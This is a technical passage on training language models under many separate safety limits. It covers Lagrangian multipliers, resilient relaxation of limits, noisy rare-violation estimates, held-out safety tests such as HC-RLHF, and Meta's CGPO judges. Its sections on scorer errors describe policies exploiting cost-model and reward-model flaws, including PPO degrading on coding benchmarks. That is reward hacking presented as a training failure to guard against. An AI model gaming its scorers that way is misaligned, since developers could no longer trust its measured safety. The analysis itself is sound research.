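Gates and joint limits reduce several requirements to one score, but a company with ten or twenty requirements will usually want to control some of them separately. Each requirement controlled separately adds a weight or limit to choose, a scorer that can be wrong, and a rate to check before release.

### Choosing weights and limits

Suppose a developer gives each objective a weight in steps of 0.1, and the weights must add up to 1. There are 11 possible settings for two objectives, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. Ren and colleagues trained separate Alpaca-7B models, each of which took about 2.4 hours on eight A100 processors. At that rate, trying every setting for ten objectives would take about 25 years.

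The grid would also be too coarse. Only one of the 92,378 settings, the one with equal weights, gives all ten objectives a positive weight. Every other setting gives at least one objective zero weight, so its solution is not guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal. With steps of 0.05 there are about ten million settings, of which 92,378 have only positive weights.

A developer wouldn't search such a grid exhaustively. They can start from a guess and raise the weight on any requirement the model fails. They can also train a single model that takes the weights as an input, which needs only one training run. With either method, they still have to evaluate the model at different settings. Chamon and Ribeiro note that fixed penalties become harder to choose as constraints are added, because good values depend on the problem and can interact in complicated ways.

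Lagrangian training makes these adjustments within a single run and stores only one extra number per requirement. It may need a smaller step size as requirements are added, because a step size that works for one requirement can overshoot badly with twenty. For example, if twenty costs have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, raising all the multipliers by the same amount changes each average cost 10.5 times as much as raising only that cost's multiplier.

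The developer also has to choose a limit for every requirement. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) point out in *Resilient Constrained Learning* that a limit's effect on helpfulness is often unknown until training is over.

### Less room to meet every limit

Strict feasibility requires a single policy with slack on every limit at once. Let π̂ be such a policy, let sᵢ be its slack on limit i, and let s be the smallest of these slacks. They give an upper bound on the multipliers:

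1. When the duality gap is zero, the highest value of the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers is the constrained optimum p*.
2. The policy π̂ cannot score more than this, so J(π̂) + λ₁s₁ + … + λₘsₘ ≤ p*.
3. Every slack is at least s, so replacing each sᵢ with s and rearranging gives

λ₁ + … + λₘ ≤ (p* − J(π̂))/s.

This extends the bound of Wachi and colleagues from one multiplier to the sum of all multipliers. *Primal subgradient methods with predefined stepsizes* (2023) uses the inequality in step 2 to bound the multipliers in general convex problems. *Descent With Approximate Multipliers is Enough* (2015) uses the related result that strict feasibility keeps the set of optimal multipliers bounded.

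Adding requirements can raise the bound on the multipliers by reducing the slack, even though the number of requirements does not appear in the bound. Suppose the constrained optimum has an objective of 7, and a more cautious model has an objective of 4 and at least 5 percentage points of slack on every limit. The multipliers then add up to at most 0.6 per percentage point. If further requirements leave the best model with an objective of 4 only half a point of slack, the bound rises to 6.

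A new limit that the model already meets has a multiplier of zero and leaves the other multipliers unchanged, so the multipliers do not have to rise when the bound does. In the three-response example, though, adding a limit on B raised their total from 2.884 to 5.485.

The duality-gap bound of Zhang and colleagues grows with the total. With the earlier values of M = 50 and β = 0.1, raising the total from 1 to 10 increases the bound from about 100ν to about 550ν. Their result also requires one setting of the network's weights to meet every limit with an average margin greater than Mν, which becomes harder with each new limit.

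### When the limits conflict

When no policy can meet every limit, some multipliers grow without bound, as they did with the limits of 10%, 30% and 50% on responses A, B and C. The reward eventually has almost no influence on training.

With twenty limits, the conflict may involve only a few of them. The developer can identify these by their multipliers, which keep rising, then stop the run and decide which limit to loosen.

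Resilient constrained learning automates this decision. It raises each limit from bᵢ to bᵢ + uᵢ and subtracts a charge h(u) for the loosening from the objective. As with the quadratic relaxation of limits on single examples, a charge of ρ(u₁² + … + uₘ²) gives

uᵢ = λᵢ/(2ρ).

*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives the same proportionality for limits on each layer of a network.

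Hounie and colleagues prove that a best relaxation exists if the optimal loss is a convex function of the limits, and that it is unique if the penalty for relaxing them is strictly convex. In their example with a single limit, the multiplier becomes extremely large near the point of infeasibility, while the quadratic penalty rises slowly at first. As the limit loosens, the multiplier falls and the penalty rises faster, until loosening the limit further would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the loss.

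During training, the program updates the loosening and the multiplier together:

- uᵢ ← max(0, uᵢ − η(2ρuᵢ − λᵢ))
- λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + α(E[cᵢ] − bᵢ − uᵢ))

Here η and α are step sizes. The table shows the resulting policies for the limits on A, B and C, first with ρ = 20 for every limit and then with ρ = 200 for A alone.

| Response | Limit | Equal charges | Ten times the charge for A |
|---|---|---|---|
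| A | 10% | 17.6% | 11.2% |
| B | 30% | 33.5% | 36.1% |
| C | 50% | 49.0% | 52.7% |

With equal charges, the method loosens the limit on A most because A has the highest reward. This would be the wrong choice if A were the most dangerous response. The multiplier measures how much a limit reduces the objective, not how much harm a violation does, so the developer has to set the charges to reflect that harm.

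The experiments show a similar pattern. In one, many clients trained an image classifier together, and a separate limit kept each client's loss close to the average. The method loosened the limits most for clients with many images from rare classes. Hounie and colleagues ranked the clients by accuracy and compared the accuracy at each rank with that under fixed limits. On CIFAR10, accuracy improved at 77% to 79% of the ranks, by at most 2.1 percentage points, while the largest fall was 10.0 points. On Fashion-MNIST, it improved at 92% to 94% of the ranks, by at most 4.8 points, and the largest fall was 23.3 points.

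If the clients were categories of harm, this would make a model slightly better in most categories and much worse in one or two. A safety team would rarely want that, so it should keep fixed limits for the most serious categories.

Relaxation worked better when some of the requirements were mistaken. Hounie and colleagues trained digit classifiers with limits on their loss for rotated, shifted and rescaled images, although not every dataset had all these symmetries. Relaxed limits gave higher accuracy than fixed limits or no limits on all five versions of the data, beating fixed limits by 0.1 to 1.5 points. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) extends the method to reinforcement learning for cases where the developer does not know suitable limits before training.

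### Rare violations

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of its responses, the limit is 0.05%, and each batch contains 512 responses. About 60% of batches contain no violation, so the measured rate is zero and the multiplier falls. A single violation puts the measured rate at 0.2%, four times the limit.

The updates are correct on average but very noisy. The measured rate has a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points, nearly three times the true excess of 0.05 points. To reduce the standard deviation to a tenth of the true rate, the program would need to average 100,000 responses, or about 195 batches.

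Clipping the multiplier at zero biases it upward. When the model is just within its limit, the multiplier should be zero, but noise sometimes raises it, and clipping cancels some of the falls that would offset these rises.

The policy update has a similar problem. A rule's yes/no cost has no effect on the update if the batch contains no violations of that rule, however large the multiplier. With ten rules, each broken independently in 0.1% of responses, only about one batch in 9,000 contains a violation of every rule.

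Such low rates are common when many requirements share a batch. If the 512 responses cover ten kinds of request equally, each kind gets about 51. A model that breaks a rule in 1% of its responses to one kind of request will then show no violations of that rule in 60% of batches.

The simplest remedy is to sample more prompts that test the rare requirement and to set the limit on the violation rate for those prompts. A graded cost also helps because it can distinguish a barely safe response from a clearly safe one. Averaging over more batches also reduces the noise but can make oscillation worse.

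### Errors in many scorers

Suppose each cost model's estimate of its average cost has an independent, normally distributed error. One model's estimate has a 2% chance of being too low by more than two standard deviations. With ten models, the chance that at least one estimate is too low by that much is 21%.

Training makes these errors more harmful because it favours responses whose costs the models underestimate. In the closed-form policy, each cost multiplies a response's probability by exp(−λᵢcᵢ/β). Suppose the errors of cost model i on the reference model's responses are normal, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of d, and are unrelated to the true scores or to the other models' errors. After training, the average error is

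−λᵢd²/β.

With d = 0.5, λᵢ = 1 and β = 0.1, the measured cost is 2.5 points below the true cost. A model that appears to meet its limit exactly therefore exceeds it by 2.5 points.

Adding more cost models does not change the error from each one, but the errors add up in the net reward. With ten such models, the average response looks 25 points better than it is. Real errors are not exactly normal or independent, so these figures only illustrate how a small β and large multipliers make the problem worse.

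A developer with one reward model can stop training before the policy exploits the reward model's flaws too heavily. With several reward models, the best time to stop may be different for each. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) make this argument about training on many tasks in *The Perfect Blend*. In their experiments, a model trained with PPO became much worse on two coding benchmarks after a certain number of steps, which they attribute to flaws in the reward model.

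Hounie and colleagues' main guarantee for resilient learning fails with probability at most (3m + 2)δ, where m is the number of requirements and δ is the chance that one type of estimate is inaccurate. To keep this bound at 5%, δ must be 1% for one requirement and 0.16% for ten. The necessary sample size usually grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so ten requirements need at most about 40% more data per requirement than one does. But if each requirement concerns a different kind of prompt, each needs its own sample. More data also reduces only random errors, not errors that the scorer makes consistently.

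### Testing the finished model

Even a well-tuned multiplier does not prove that the final model meets its limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore add a test on prompts that they keep out of training. Their method, HC-RLHF, has three steps:

1. The developer divides the prompts into a training set and a test set.
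2. Lagrangian training uses a stricter limit, E[c] + K·S[c] ≤ b, where S[c] is the standard deviation of the cost and K is larger when there are fewer samples.
3. The trained model answers the test prompts. If the average cost plus a statistical margin is within the limit, the developer accepts the model. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found".

The margin is the standard deviation of the test costs times t/√n, where n is the number of test responses and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For a failure probability of δ = 10% and 4,000 responses, it is only 0.02 standard deviations. The guarantee comes from the test, and the stricter training limit just makes the model more likely to pass.

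The method can return an unsafe model only if the test's upper bound is below the model's true average cost, which happens with a probability of at most δ. This bound on the probability assumes that the sample average is approximately normal and that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test.

The guarantee also covers only the cost model's scores. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons, omitting the term that Safe RLHF uses to put safe and unsafe responses on opposite sides of zero. A score of zero therefore has no fixed meaning, yet they use it as the threshold for harm. Their published pseudocode also compares the upper bound with zero whatever the limit is, although the proof requires first subtracting the limit from the costs.

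In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 10%, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials do not show whether the test would have rejected an unsafe one.

In another experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter model, Chittepu and colleagues tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed the two strictest, but they ran only one trial for each limit. They also used GPT-4 to compare the two methods' responses to 100 prompts. HC-RLHF won by 55 to 30 on helpfulness and by 46 to 29 on harmlessness, with the rest tied.

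HC-RLHF has only one cost limit. With twenty, the need for a statistical correction depends on what the developer wants to claim:

- **Releasing a model only if it passes every test.** No correction is necessary. A model that breaks a limit still has to pass the test for that limit, and the chance of this is at most δ.
- **Claiming that all twenty upper bounds are correct.** If each bound is wrong 5% of the time, independently, at least one is wrong 64% of the time. Using δ/20 for each bound keeps the total at or below δ.
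- **Testing several models until one passes.** With k candidates the error can reach kδ, so each test should use δ/k. If the developer retrains a model in response to its test results, the next test needs new prompts.

Requiring a model to pass every test also raises the chance of rejecting a safe one. If a safe model passes each of twenty independent tests 95% of the time, it passes all of them only 36% of the time. Using a larger test set for each requirement reduces this problem.

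Strict limits require large test sets even for a single requirement. To show with 95% confidence that a violation rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 responses with no violations. Correcting for twenty simultaneous bounds raises this to about 6,000 responses for each requirement.

### How many limits have experiments used?

The theory covers any number of limits, but most experiments on language models have used one or two. The table shows how many separate limits some of the main experiments used.

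| Limits | Method or paper | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe RLHF, C-DPO, PD-DPO, SACPO, MoCAN, RePO, CS-RLHF, HC-RLHF | safety |
| 1 | AWARE | one chosen property, such as safety or faithfulness |
| 2 | CAID | harmlessness and humour |
| 2 | *Safety as a Budget* | harmful assistance and needless refusals |
| 2, on every example | *Every Sample Counts* | refusing unsafe prompts and not refusing harmless ones |
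| 3 | *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* | wrong answers and two kinds of invalid output |

AWARE, the method Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues present in *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026), samples several responses to each prompt and strengthens the alignment signal when their alignment scores are low or vary widely. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a framework with one main objective and a lower bound on each secondary one.

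A single limit can cover many concerns, as it did for the 14 categories of harm in Safe RLHF, but good results in one category can then offset bad results in another. Fourteen separate limits would prevent this but would cause the measurement problems described above.

Training with a limit on every example already uses thousands of multipliers, so their number is not itself a computational obstacle. It is harder to find one model that meets several demanding limits at once. CAID's average scores met both of its limits in only 7 of 14 settings, so there is little reason to assume that the same approach would work reliably with ten limits.

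### Meta's mixture of judges

Xu and colleagues at Meta handled a larger set of requirements without multipliers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 70B for five tasks: general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, user engagement, and resisting harmful requests. Their method, CGPO, assigns each prompt to one task and uses that task's reward model, judges and training settings.

In CGPO, each judge tests whether a response meets one requirement. Some judges are simple programs that check a mathematical answer or run code. Others are language models that check for factual errors, safety violations or needless refusals. If a response fails any of the task's judges, CGPO treats the whole response as a violation.

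In the policy-gradient version, a response that fails gets a reward of zero. A response that passes gets

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, ȳ)),

where ȳ is a baseline response to the same prompt. This estimates the probability that y is better than the baseline. It is always positive, as a gate requires, and it is easier to compare across prompts than the raw score.

Xu and colleagues argue that no single weighted sum suits every prompt. A mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may work well for ordinary questions but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. Dividing prompts by task lets training focus on safety for harmful requests without making chat responses overly cautious.

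CGPO's reported gains over PPO are 12.5% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and 5% on the HumanEval coding benchmark. CGPO also avoided PPO's collapse in coding. Its judges may explain much of this, because they can check whether an answer is correct, which a reward model trained on preferences often gets wrong.

Adding a judge adds another chance of wrongly failing a good response, although it does not add a multiplier. CGPO still combines the gradients from the five tasks using weights that the developer sets in advance. The tasks also still share one network, so training on one can make the model worse at another.

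Assigning each prompt to a single task also causes problems when several requirements apply to the same response. If the system classifies a request for a former partner's address as general chat, only the chat judges check the reply. The company would have to add privacy and harassment judges to the general chat task, or to every task where such a request might appear.

CGPO shows that Meta has tried strict judges on a 70-billion-parameter model. It was a 2024 research project that relied mainly on open data, so it does not establish how Meta or other companies combine safety objectives in their current assistants.
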